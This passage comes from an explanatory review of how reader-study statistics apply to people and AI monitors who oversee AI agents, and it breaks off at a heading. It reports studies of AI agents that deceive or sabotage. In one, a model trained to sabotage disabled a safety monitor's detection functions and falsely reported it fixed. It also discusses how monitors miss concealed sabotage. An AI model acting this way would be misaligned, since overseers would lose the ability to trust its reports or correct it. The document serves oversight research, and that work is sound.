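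Real studies are often smaller than this. Hillis describes 4 to 10 readers and 25 to 100 cases of each kind as typical. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of AI assistance in cancer diagnosis and found medians of 5.5 readers and about 160 images. The older studies reviewed by Dendumrongsup and colleagues had a median of 6 readers, 48 patients with the disease and 38 without it, and their average AUC difference was 0.05. If the variances resembled those in the aorta study, a typical one of these older studies had about half the cases it needed to detect a difference of that size reliably.

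### AI models as overseers

Even hundreds of runs of one AI overseer on the same case are repeated measurements of a single overseer, not judgments from additional overseers. Averaging them reduces the error from the model's inconsistency between runs. It doesn't reduce other errors, including those the model makes consistently and those that come from which cases happened to be in the test set.

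Suppose a model's AUC has an error variance of 0.003, of which 0.0025 comes from the choice of cases and 0.0005 from variation between runs. The standard error is 0.055 with one run and 0.050 with 20. An analyst who treated the 20 runs as independent readers would calculate √(0.003/20), or 0.012, which is about a quarter of the correct value. Standard MRMC software would account for the shared cases, but it would treat runs of a single model as different overseers. It would therefore estimate almost no variation between overseers, and its results would seem to apply to AI overseers in general.

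Running a model several times on the same case measures the variation within an overseer, which is seldom practical to measure with radiologists. A developer can also average the ratings from these runs, which often improves the ranking of cases. But averaging creates a different and more expensive overseer, so its AUC should not be used as the AUC of a monitor that will run once per transcript. Repeating an identical prompt also does not test robustness to irrelevant changes. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes separate repeatability studies, which check whether an AI system's output changes when a patient is imaged again or with a different device. An equivalent test for oversight would be to reformat a transcript or reword the monitor's instructions and check whether the verdict changes.

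Different models can count as different readers, but it is hard to say what population they represent. Five models might include two versions from one developer, and all five might have learned from much the same text. Their errors would have a high Cov2, and a sixth model would add little information. For most purposes it is clearer to treat the models as fixed and report each one separately. A company choosing a monitor wants to know how each candidate will do on new cases, and an average over models it will not use would help little.

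The number of distinct cases is the main limit on precision. *Beyond Accuracy* collected 4,551 usable judgments from five models, but they all came from variations on 19 tasks. Its conclusions would have been considerably firmer with more tasks, but more runs on the same tasks would have added little, even though they would have been easy to add.

A study can also compare one fixed AI overseer with a sample of humans. At the US Food and Drug Administration, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, compared human readers with a neural network trained to tell a short line from a pair of dots in simulated brain scans. They wanted to show that the network's share of correct answers was within 10 percentage points of the readers' share. After a pilot with three readers and 50 pairs of images, they calculated that they needed four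 readers and 640 pairs. They used a split-plot design, in which each reader judged 160 pairs that no other reader saw, under four imaging conditions. The network scored 0.3 to 6.5 points higher than the readers, depending on the condition, and all four confidence intervals stayed within the 10-point margin. In one condition the interval ran from 3.4 to 9.5 points, so the network was measurably better than the readers and still counted as similar. Developers who want to claim that a monitor matches human reviewers should set a margin small enough that a difference within it would not matter in practice.

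### What published studies leave out

Anyone who wants to check a reader study needs to know who judged what, under which conditions, and with what results. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found that much of this was missing from the 51 studies they reviewed, all of which used the AUC:

- 21 studies showed no ROC curve. Of the 30 that did, only 4 showed the data points behind it, so readers of the others could not tell how much of the curve was extrapolation.
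- Only 3 described how the confidence scores were distributed, and only 6 said that they had trained readers to use the scale.
- 28 left it unclear whether readers knew how common the disease was in the test set.
- 13 gave no results for individual readers, so a single unusual reader could have produced the average without anyone noticing.

When the AUC did not change significantly, researchers tended to blame a small sample or claim that the two conditions were equivalent. A non-significant result from a small study supports neither conclusion. Hillis and Schartz advise reporting a confidence interval for the difference in AUC, which shows whether an important effect is still possible.

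Newer work has similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues had some or high concern about bias in 17 of the 34 studies they reviewed, mainly because of the order in which readers saw the two conditions. Only 2 of the 34 reported a confidence interval for the difference between the conditions, although the studies were done to measure that difference. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* that radiology research on language models is poorly reported. The COMET Initiative's register of projects to standardize what health studies measure includes one that is developing a common set of outcomes and design guidance for MRMC studies of AI-assisted image reading.

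Researchers who study AI oversight can avoid most of these failures by publishing every rating and verdict, with anonymous labels for the overseer and the case. Others could then recalculate the results with a different method, or check whether a few cases account for them. Hillis and Schartz also ask researchers to publish their estimated variances and covariances, which they say rarely happens. These estimates would be especially useful in AI oversight, where anyone planning a study now has few values to work from except those from radiology.

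## What experiments with overseers have found

Researchers have tested overseers on both finding mistakes and detecting deception. A good hit rate for mistakes is weak evidence of how well the same person would detect deception. An AI system that makes an honest mistake has no reason to hide it, so a careful check has a good chance of finding it, but a deceptive system may write its explanations so that the overseer looks in the wrong place. An overseer who does find a flaw must still decide whether it was deliberate.

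### People checking an agent's answers for mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and records its steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Nobody had instructed the agent to mislead them, so the studies cover only its mistakes.

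In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed the estimate. Participants could change a task partway through, so the study cannot provide a reliable hit rate.

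In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of a summary. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a specification, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, so the errors in the specification tasks may just have been easier to catch. People who approved a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is worrying because a deceptive agent could easily describe a reasonable process.

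The third study is the closest to a reader study. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface built around the specification. Half the answers were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The published averages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
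| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help participants catch more errors, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants approved 68 of 96 answers although only 48 were correct, so they were reluctant to flag answers in both conditions.

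The effects are also uncertain. Accuracy changed by 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. Participants found errors faster by 0.65 standard deviations, but that interval (−0.12 to 1.54) also includes zero. Confidence after a missed error rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval (0.01 to 1.88) that only just excludes zero. This rise should still concern designers most, because a reviewer who is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

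The hit rate is 54% (26 of 48), with an exact confidence interval of about 39% to 69%. That interval is too narrow because the 48 verdicts concern only four different wrong answers. The same data could also produce an ROC curve, since combining each verdict with its confidence rating would give a 14-point scale from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong".

People probably check less thoroughly in everyday life than these participants did. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser freely, and several said they would not make the same effort in everyday life, especially for low-stakes tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The interviews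 did not measure accuracy, but a developer who relies on that shortcut would miss any error the tests do not cover.

### Physicians, AI judges and missing information

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, where the draft got something wrong. The paper cites no false-alarm rate for the physicians, so it is unclear whether they had trouble telling errors from correct text or were reluctant to edit.

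Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on a related task. Some doctors use an AI "scribe" to draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second model then checks the note against the transcript. Their test set contained 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with a fact added or altered, and 112 clean notes. They based the answer key on the transcripts rather than on clinicians' own notes because an AI audit of 98 such notes found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one.

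The researchers first measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the clean version of the same note, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, all using one GPT-family model, the judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. In practice, a judge has no clean version to compare against. On single notes, the AUC for omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58, so the judges could barely tell an incomplete note from a complete one.

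Telling a judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, with or without omissions. One yes/no judge, asked only whether a note was faithful to the transcript, flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of clean ones. When the instructions also asked about completeness, the rates rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. The hit rate quadrupled, but *d′*, which measures how well the judge told the two kinds of notes apart, rose only from about 0.04 to 0.23.

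What did help was a change of procedure, in which the judge first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note. The researchers built one version as a series of separate steps and obtained another as a single prompt, written by an automated optimizer. A Gemini model with one of the original prompts provides a useful comparison:

| Judge | Omissions caught | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
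|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Fact checking in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |
| Gemini with an ordinary prompt | 19.9% | 2.1% | 1.19 |

The single prompt caught significantly more omissions than the separate steps, but the values of *d′* suggest that this was mainly because it flagged more readily. The false-alarm rates are based on only 3 and 7 false alarms among the 112 clean notes, so neither value of *d′* is precise. The researchers also chose both flagging rules after the fact, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new notes.

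The Gemini result suggests that switching models can improve discrimination about as much as the new procedure did. But Gemini was allowed a little reasoning before it answered, while the GPT-family judges with ordinary prompts were allowed none, so its advantage over them may come from the model or from the reasoning. Both fact-checking methods in the table also allowed reasoning, so part of their gain may come from that rather than from the new procedure. Gemini was still much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. All the fact-checking methods had trouble detecting an omission when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

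Fox and colleagues conclude that the gap between omissions and other errors is probably characteristic of AI judges, since Biro's physicians did not show it. That is plausible but not well established, because the physicians did a different task with different documents. Other human results that the paper cites vary widely. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The twelve radiologists in a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, but their task was easier because the surrounding text showed that words were missing. Asking physicians to judge the same 405 notes as the AI judges would show whether they have the same gap.

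Nobody in these studies was trying to deceive the reviewer. The results are still relevant to deception, because an agent can hide a failed test by leaving it out of its report instead of lying about it.

### Members of the public trying to spot deception

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested deception directly with an online detective game in Italian. A player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. One agent is told to tell the truth, and the other is allowed to lie. The player can ask each agent up to four questions, then must decide which one to shut off.

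Over three days, the public completed 415 games and chose the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 61%. The interval treats the games as independent, although some people may have played several. The AUC is the probability of ranking a deceptive agent as more suspicious than a truthful one, so this result corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, or a *d′* of about 0.24.

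The players missed clues in the answers. The deceptive agent tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, and a simple rule using these features identified it 75.6% of the time (a *d′* of about 1.0). If the researchers chose the rule after looking at these games, it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Players also asked only about four of the eight questions allowed per game, so some of their failure may be due to a lack of effort.

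Two features of the game limit what it can show about oversight. Players knew that exactly one agent was deceptive, so they never had to decide whether to raise an alarm. The reference standard was also the agent's secret role rather than its behavior, so an agent with permission to lie counted as deceptive even if it answered every question truthfully and gave the player no lie to detect.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts to non-experts recruited online. Three to five people judged each transcript, and the researchers also took a majority vote. GPT-5-mini judged each of the same transcripts 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its verdict.

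| Set of transcripts | Test cases | One person | Majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by agents) | 64 | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

These scores are shares of correct verdicts, so they depend on how many of the transcripts were deceptive. About 64% of the Hidden Agenda transcripts and 67% of the Web of Lies transcripts were, so calling every transcript deceptive would earn about those scores. The majority vote clearly did better than that on Hidden Agenda, with an interval of roughly 72% to 91%. On Web of Lies, the interval was about 61% to 83%, so the vote may have been no better than calling every transcript deceptive. Hit rates and false-alarm rates would show how much of each score came from recognizing deception.

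People did much worse on SHADE-Arena, where an agent's sabotage can be hidden in routine work. According to Xu and colleagues, people noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at catching sabotage within ordinary operations. On all three sets, the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so a company could not use that confidence to decide which transcripts to send to a person.

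### Auditing research code for sabotage

Auditing Sabotage Bench (2026) tests whether overseers can detect sabotage that changes a study's main finding. It contains nine machine-learning codebases, each with an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions. In each audit, the overseer receives a research paper and its code, which has a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and rates the likelihood of sabotage from 0 to 100. The overseer also proposes up to five fixes in order of priority, which tests whether they found the actual problem.

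The human auditors had 15 minutes with the paper and then an hour and 45 minutes with the code. They could use language models and also received an audit by GPT-5.2, so their results measure how well people audit with AI assistance. Several said they relied heavily on that assistance.

| | People with AI assistance | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Right fix listed first | 38% | 42% |
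| Right fix among the five | 54% | 53% |

People and the model found the actual problem about equally often, but the model's ratings separated sabotaged from honest code better. The benchmark's creators say that people's ratings were inconsistent with one another, which lowered their AUC. Such differences could lower the AUC only if the calculation compared one person's ratings with another's. People's AUC of 0.68 therefore probably reflects the pooling error described earlier, and the average auditor may have separated the two kinds of code better than that figure suggests. Calculating a separate AUC for each auditor would show how much better.

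The difference between 0.68 and 0.77 is also small compared with the uncertainty. If the benchmark had 18 sabotaged versions, the most it could have, and one auditor read each version once, a standard formula would give the human AUC a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.89. More audits of the same versions would narrow the interval only up to a point, because there are just nine codebases. Gemini was also the best of three models tested, and choosing the best model after seeing the results tends to overstate its performance. This evidence doesn't show whether the model or the people were better.

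In this benchmark, proposing the right fix shows that an auditor found the flaw, but they would propose the same fix for an honest mistake. Only the suspicion rating shows whether they think the flaw is deliberate. That was often the harder judgment, because research code without sabotage has oddities too. People, Gemini and GPT-5.2 rated most codebases above 50. Claude Opus 4.6 rated most below 50, sometimes even after proposing the correct fix. A company that acted only on ratings above 50 would have dismissed sabotage that Claude had already located.

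The AUC can also stay about the same while finding the problem becomes much easier. The best auditor's AUC was 0.77 when a person wrote the sabotage and 0.80 when Claude did, but the highest rate at which an auditor listed the right fix first rose from 42% to 68%.

Sabotage was much harder to find when it consisted of a poor design choice, such as an unsuitable setting or dataset, than when it was an error in code or mathematics. Gemini's five proposed fixes nearly always included the right one for errors in code or mathematics. For four of the cases with poor design choices, every kind of auditor found the right fix less than 20% of the time. The creators think the hardest cases are those where the paper never mentions a crucial choice. This is consistent with the difficulty AI judges had with omissions in medical notes.

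The sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues found an AUC of 0.59, lower than the 0.68 here, but its wide interval easily includes 0.68, so the two results are consistent. Together they suggest that people with a few hours and an AI assistant detect some research sabotage, but far from all of it.

### One auditor and five models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. In this audit, the overseer judges a whole model instead of a single transcript. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent tested the models in a wide range of situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor, Samuel Bowman, then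 had two hours to identify which models were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, for a hit rate of 3 of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 0 of 2. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Five cases provide very little information about either the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. For 3 hits out of 3, the exact 95% interval for the hit rate starts at 29%, the cube root of 0.025, because an auditor with that hit rate would catch all three saboteurs only 2.5% of the time. For no false alarms out of 2, the interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 1 − √0.025, or 84%. An audit that missed most saboteurs and flagged most benign models could therefore have produced this perfect score. The auditor would have to catch 36 saboteurs out of 36 to bring the lower end of the hit-rate interval above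 90%.

The result is an encouraging sign that the procedure can work, but it does not show how often it will. The 2,100 transcripts do not help estimate that rate, since each model is still only one case. More auditors would not help much either, although they would show whether the result depends on Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

The automated agent's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that the human made the difference (the exact 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91%). According to the researchers, the agent's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts into one report. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The agent would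 have scored well if the test had counted each transcript, rather than each model, as a case.

The benign models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. One gave a false report while acting as a monitor. The researchers say that if the benign models had behaved better, the misalignment scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur.

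The saboteurs were easy to catch, however. Anthropic had not trained them to hide their sabotage from auditors. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one model disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported that it was fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues expect models to be much harder to catch if their sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or if they behave well whenever they suspect a test. The audit shows that a person can recognize blatant sabotage among thousands of transcripts, but not whether the same person would detect a model that conceals it.

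### Comparing the experiments

These experiments do not show whether mistakes or deception are easier to detect, because they also differ in the difficulty of the cases, the time allowed and the expertise of the overseers. None of them made a fair comparison. That would require giving the same overseers two versions of each case with the same flaw, one in which the agent makes the error openly and one in which it writes its report to conceal the error.

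The table shows the main result for human overseers in each experiment, and for AI judges in the study of medical notes. The intervals for Grunde-McLaughlin's participants and for the AI judge treat verdicts as independent, so they are too narrow. The interval for Auditing Sabotage Bench assumes a single reading of each version.

| Experiment | What overseers looked for | Overseers and cases | Share of cases with the problem | Result | 95% interval |
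|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Mistakes in an agent's answers | 12 employees, 8 answers | 50% | 54% hits, 4% false alarms | Hits: 39% to 69% |
| Biro and colleagues | Mistakes in drafted messages | Physicians | – | About 25% to 33% hits | – |
| Fox and colleagues, single prompt | Omissions in medical notes | 1 AI model, 405 notes | 72% | 37% hits, 6% false alarms | Hits: 31% to 43% |
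| Candussio and colleagues | The deceptive one of two agents | Public, 415 games | One of each pair | 57% correct | 52% to 61% |
| Xu and colleagues, Web of Lies | Deception in transcripts | Majority of lay raters, 60 transcripts | About 67% | 73% correct | 61% to 83% |
| Auditing Sabotage Bench | Sabotage of research code | People with AI assistance, 9 codebases | 50% | AUC 0.68 | About 0.47 to 0.89 |
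| Shenoy and colleagues | Sabotage of research | 25 people with AI assistance, 22 records | 55% | AUC 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Models trained to sabotage openly | 1 person with an AI agent, 5 models | 60% | 3 of 3 hits, 0 of 2 false alarms | Hits: 29% to 100%; false alarms: 0% to 84% |

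## Testing whether an AI assistant improves an overseer

Overseers increasingly get help from AI models, such as a monitor's suspicion score, a written critique or a summary of the transcript. Radiologists have long used a similar aid, computer-aided detection (CAD) software that marks suspicious areas on an image, and have developed several ways to test whether it helps.

### Collecting readings with and without the aid

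In a crossover study, each reader judges every case both alone and with the aid, with a washout period in between. Ideally, half the cases come with the aid in the first round and the other half in the second. Readers may still remember cases from the first round. They may also learn something from the aid that improves their later unaided readings, which makes the aid look less useful than it is. Some investigators prevent this by having everyone read all the cases alone first, but then memory and practice can only favor the aided readings.

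In sequential reading, the reader judges a case alone, records a verdict, then sees the aid and may change the verdict. Investigators can see which verdicts changed, and readers don't have to forget a case before judging it again with the aid. However, readers who know that help is coming may search less carefully at first, which makes the aid look better than it is. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the aid appeared than when they had no aid. A second look may also improve the verdict by itself, whatever the aid shows.

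In concurrent reading, the aid is visible from the start, as when a monitor's score appears beside a transcript. The aid can draw readers' attention to what it marks and away from everything else. If overseers will use the aid this way at work, that influence is part of what the study should measure. But concurrent reading produces no unaided verdicts, so investigators have to collect those in another session or from other people.

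Using different readers in each condition, the safer choice for long transcripts, takes more people because differences in their ability no longer cancel out.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had six radiologists judge images of 258 breast lesions, half of them malignant. They rated each lesion from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant) and decided whether to recall the patient for more tests. Two weeks later, they repeated both judgments with the help of software that outlined each lesion and scored it on the same scale.

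The radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.013 to 0.050. The share of correct recall decisions rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, the hit rate rose from 94.2% to 96.3%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 36.0% to 28.4%, but none of these three changes was statistically significant. Only the AUC gain was significant, possibly because the radiologists used the same scale as the software and could improve their AUC by moving their ratings toward its scores without changing many decisions. A company that acts on overseers' verdicts should therefore give more weight to the hit and false-alarm rates than to the AUC.

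The averages also conceal opposite changes in individual readers. Here are two of the six, with *d′* and *c* calculated from their published rates:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 alone | 91% | 25% | 83% | 2.00 | −0.32 |
| Reader 1 with the aid | 97% | 36% | 80% | 2.21 | −0.76 |
| Reader 2 alone | 97% | 48% | 74% | 1.91 | −0.91 |
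| Reader 2 with the aid | 95% | 27% | 84% | 2.22 | −0.50 |

With the aid, Reader 1 found eight more cancers but also recalled 15 more patients with benign lesions. The increase in *d′* is about the size of its standard error, and this reader's AUC hardly changed (0.944 to 0.952). Most of the extra hits therefore came from a lower threshold, which could have been achieved without software by telling the reader to be more suspicious. Hit rates alone would have made the aid look successful. Reader 2 became less ready to flag, and the two readers' thresholds ended up closer together.

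All the radiologists first read the images without the software, so familiarity with the images may account for part of the improvement. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker.

### When the aid is wrong

Kwon and colleagues report how many radiologists were right on each of the 33 lesions that the software misclassified. Combining those counts with the overall results gives the accuracy on the other 225:

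| | Lesions | Correct alone | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 225 | 84% | 91% |
| Software wrong | 33 | 45% | 36% |
| All | 258 | 79% | 84% |

The drop from 45% to 36% was statistically significant and is consistent with automation bias. It barely affects the average because the software was right on 87% of the lesions. If the gain when the software is right and the loss when it is wrong did not change, the software would have to be wrong on about 42% of lesions before it did more harm than good.

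If a misaligned agent adapts to its monitor, the monitor could be wrong on a far larger share of misaligned cases than it was in testing. Investigators should therefore always report results separately for cases where the monitor was right and cases where it was wrong, and include enough of the wrong cases to measure how much the monitor's errors reduce the overseer's accuracy.

The software's 87% is also higher than the 84% that radiologists achieved with its help. A study that left out the software's score would show that the software helped the radiologists, but not that they did worse than the software alone.

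### When readers ignore a good aid

Readers can also rely on an aid too little. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that detects a dangerous narrowing of the heart's aortic valve. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, 100 of which showed severe narrowing. In the first session, they read half alone and then the other half with the software's result. Four weeks later, they read them all again with the conditions swapped.

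The software flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the other 100. The cardiologists caught 79.4% of the severe cases without the software and 83.8% with it, so they still missed about one in six even though the software had correctly flagged every one. Their AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.883, but the interval for the gain (−0.001 to 0.037) just includes zero. They also read 24% faster with the software.

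The software automatically applies guideline thresholds much like those that defined severe narrowing in the study, which makes its perfect hit rate less impressive. Most of the cardiologists' misses were in "low-gradient" cases, where the valve opening is very small but the pressure difference across it is not high. Some of these misses may have been disagreements about what counts as severe. Overseers and monitors could easily disagree in the same way about what counts as deception.

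Playford and colleagues also report a significant AUC gain of 0.028 after they excluded the one cardiologist whose accuracy fell with the aid. This result deserves little weight, because excluding a reader whose results contradict the hypothesis will nearly always make the findings look better. Some overseers will also resist good advice in practice, and a study should include them. However, the design may have understated the benefit, since all five cardiologists had used the software on 100 cases before their second set of unaided readings.

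### Rare cancers and missing marks

Half the cases in both medical studies were positive. In real screening very few are, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar tested CAD with cancers in 10% of images. In each of two experiments, 20 people with no training in mammography learned to recognize cancers and then judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition. The experimenter supplied the CAD marks instead of using real software. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a mark on the cancer, 20 had one in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the images without cancer also had a mark.

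The first experiment compared marks that were visible from the start with marks that participants could request after a first verdict. Participants requested the marks on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers with optional marks than with automatic ones (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). The second experiment compared marks that were visible from the start with marks that always appeared after a first verdict. Participants missed 21% of cancers when the marks appeared after the verdict and 29% when they were visible from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly.

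Misses were most common when a cancer had no mark, and neither optional nor delayed marks reduced these misses significantly. Kunar's experiments did not test people without the aid, but earlier work by the same group did. In that work, people missed far more cancers when the aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid, probably because they treated a missing mark as evidence that nothing was there. A monitor that displays a warning only on suspicious transcripts could likewise make overseers more likely to miss any misaligned transcript it fails to flag.

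Kunar recommends showing marks only after a first verdict. This is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than the difference between 21% and 29% suggests. The advantage came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. Participants probably changed their answer to "cancer" because the mark made them think they had missed something. Their second look lasted only about half a second, which was probably too short to search again and find the cancer. They did not have to say where the cancer was, so the changed answers counted as hits. When the mark was correct, participants who saw it late missed more cancers (11% against 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first verdict.

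### Help with detecting lies

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident were true. Each person judged ten accounts, each shown with a score from a supposed AI lie detector. The researchers made up the scores to control how often the detector was right. The scores were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and both groups knew their detector's accuracy.

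People using the better detector had an AUC of 0.76, well below the detector's own 0.90. People using the weaker one had an AUC of 0.57, not significantly different from that detector's own 0.54. The study had no unaided group, but people usually do little better than chance at detecting lies, so the better detector probably helped them. The gap between 0.76 and 0.90 may be overstated, because the human AUC appears to pool ratings from different people.

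People were especially unwilling to accept the detector's score when it indicated a lie. They moved those scores an average of 19 points out of 100 toward "truthful", but moved scores that indicated the truth only 5 points toward "lie". They also departed further from more confident scores, partly because anyone who stays near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme score than from a moderate one. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had assigned the detector's confidence at random, so its confident scores were no more likely to be right. The reluctance to accept that someone was lying matters more for oversight, because a monitor that correctly detects deception is of little use if the person reading its warning doesn't believe it.

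### Help with checking AI answers

Scalable oversight researchers look for procedures that let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested some simple procedures on two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

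In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done significantly better by accepting the chatbot's answer every time. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on questions where the chatbot was wrong. The latter finding came from an unplanned analysis of a quarter of the questions, so it needs to be replicated.

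In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, and experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

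Another ten people did the same research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for those who saw only the AI's answer. The narrow spread around the AI's own 75% suggests that most people who saw its answer followed it. Two of the ten unaided people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 others.

In earlier, more hopeful research, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't,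 an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't cover the gains on reading comprehension.

A much larger test found little overall benefit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by agents. It tested two AI aids. One showed up to three candidate answers with reasons, and the other split the task into parts and filled in those where the model's confidence was high. The majority verdict of three people was right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% when the task was split.

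On the items the model alone got wrong, however, accuracy fell from about 37% to 21% with candidate answers and from 36% to 22% with the divided task. In one test set, people also caught fewer of the unsafe plans (81% and 85% with the two aids, against 90% without) while approving more of the safe ones. At least part of that change seems to come from a lower threshold for approving plans. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to conditions at random, so some of these differences may reflect who took part in each condition.

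Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on 122 items where their model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. People adopted 61% of its wrong suggestions.

The next table compares people alone, the aid alone and the two together. The aid's score for the divided task comes from other figures that Shi and colleagues report.

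| Experiment | Measure | People alone | Aid alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Correct verdicts | 79% | 87% | 84% |
| Playford and colleagues | Hit rate | 79% | 100% | 84% |
| Loconte and colleagues, better detector | AUC | – | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Loconte and colleagues, weaker detector | AUC | – | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | Correct verdicts | 55% | 75% | 71% |
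| Recchia and colleagues, online research | Correct verdicts | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | Correct verdicts | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, divided task | Correct verdicts | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

People with the aid did better than the aid alone in only two of the eight rows, both times by margins small enough to be due to chance. A company might still want people involved because they catch some of the cases that the aid gets wrong, though they tend to catch fewer of those cases when they have the aid.

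### Where assistance has helped

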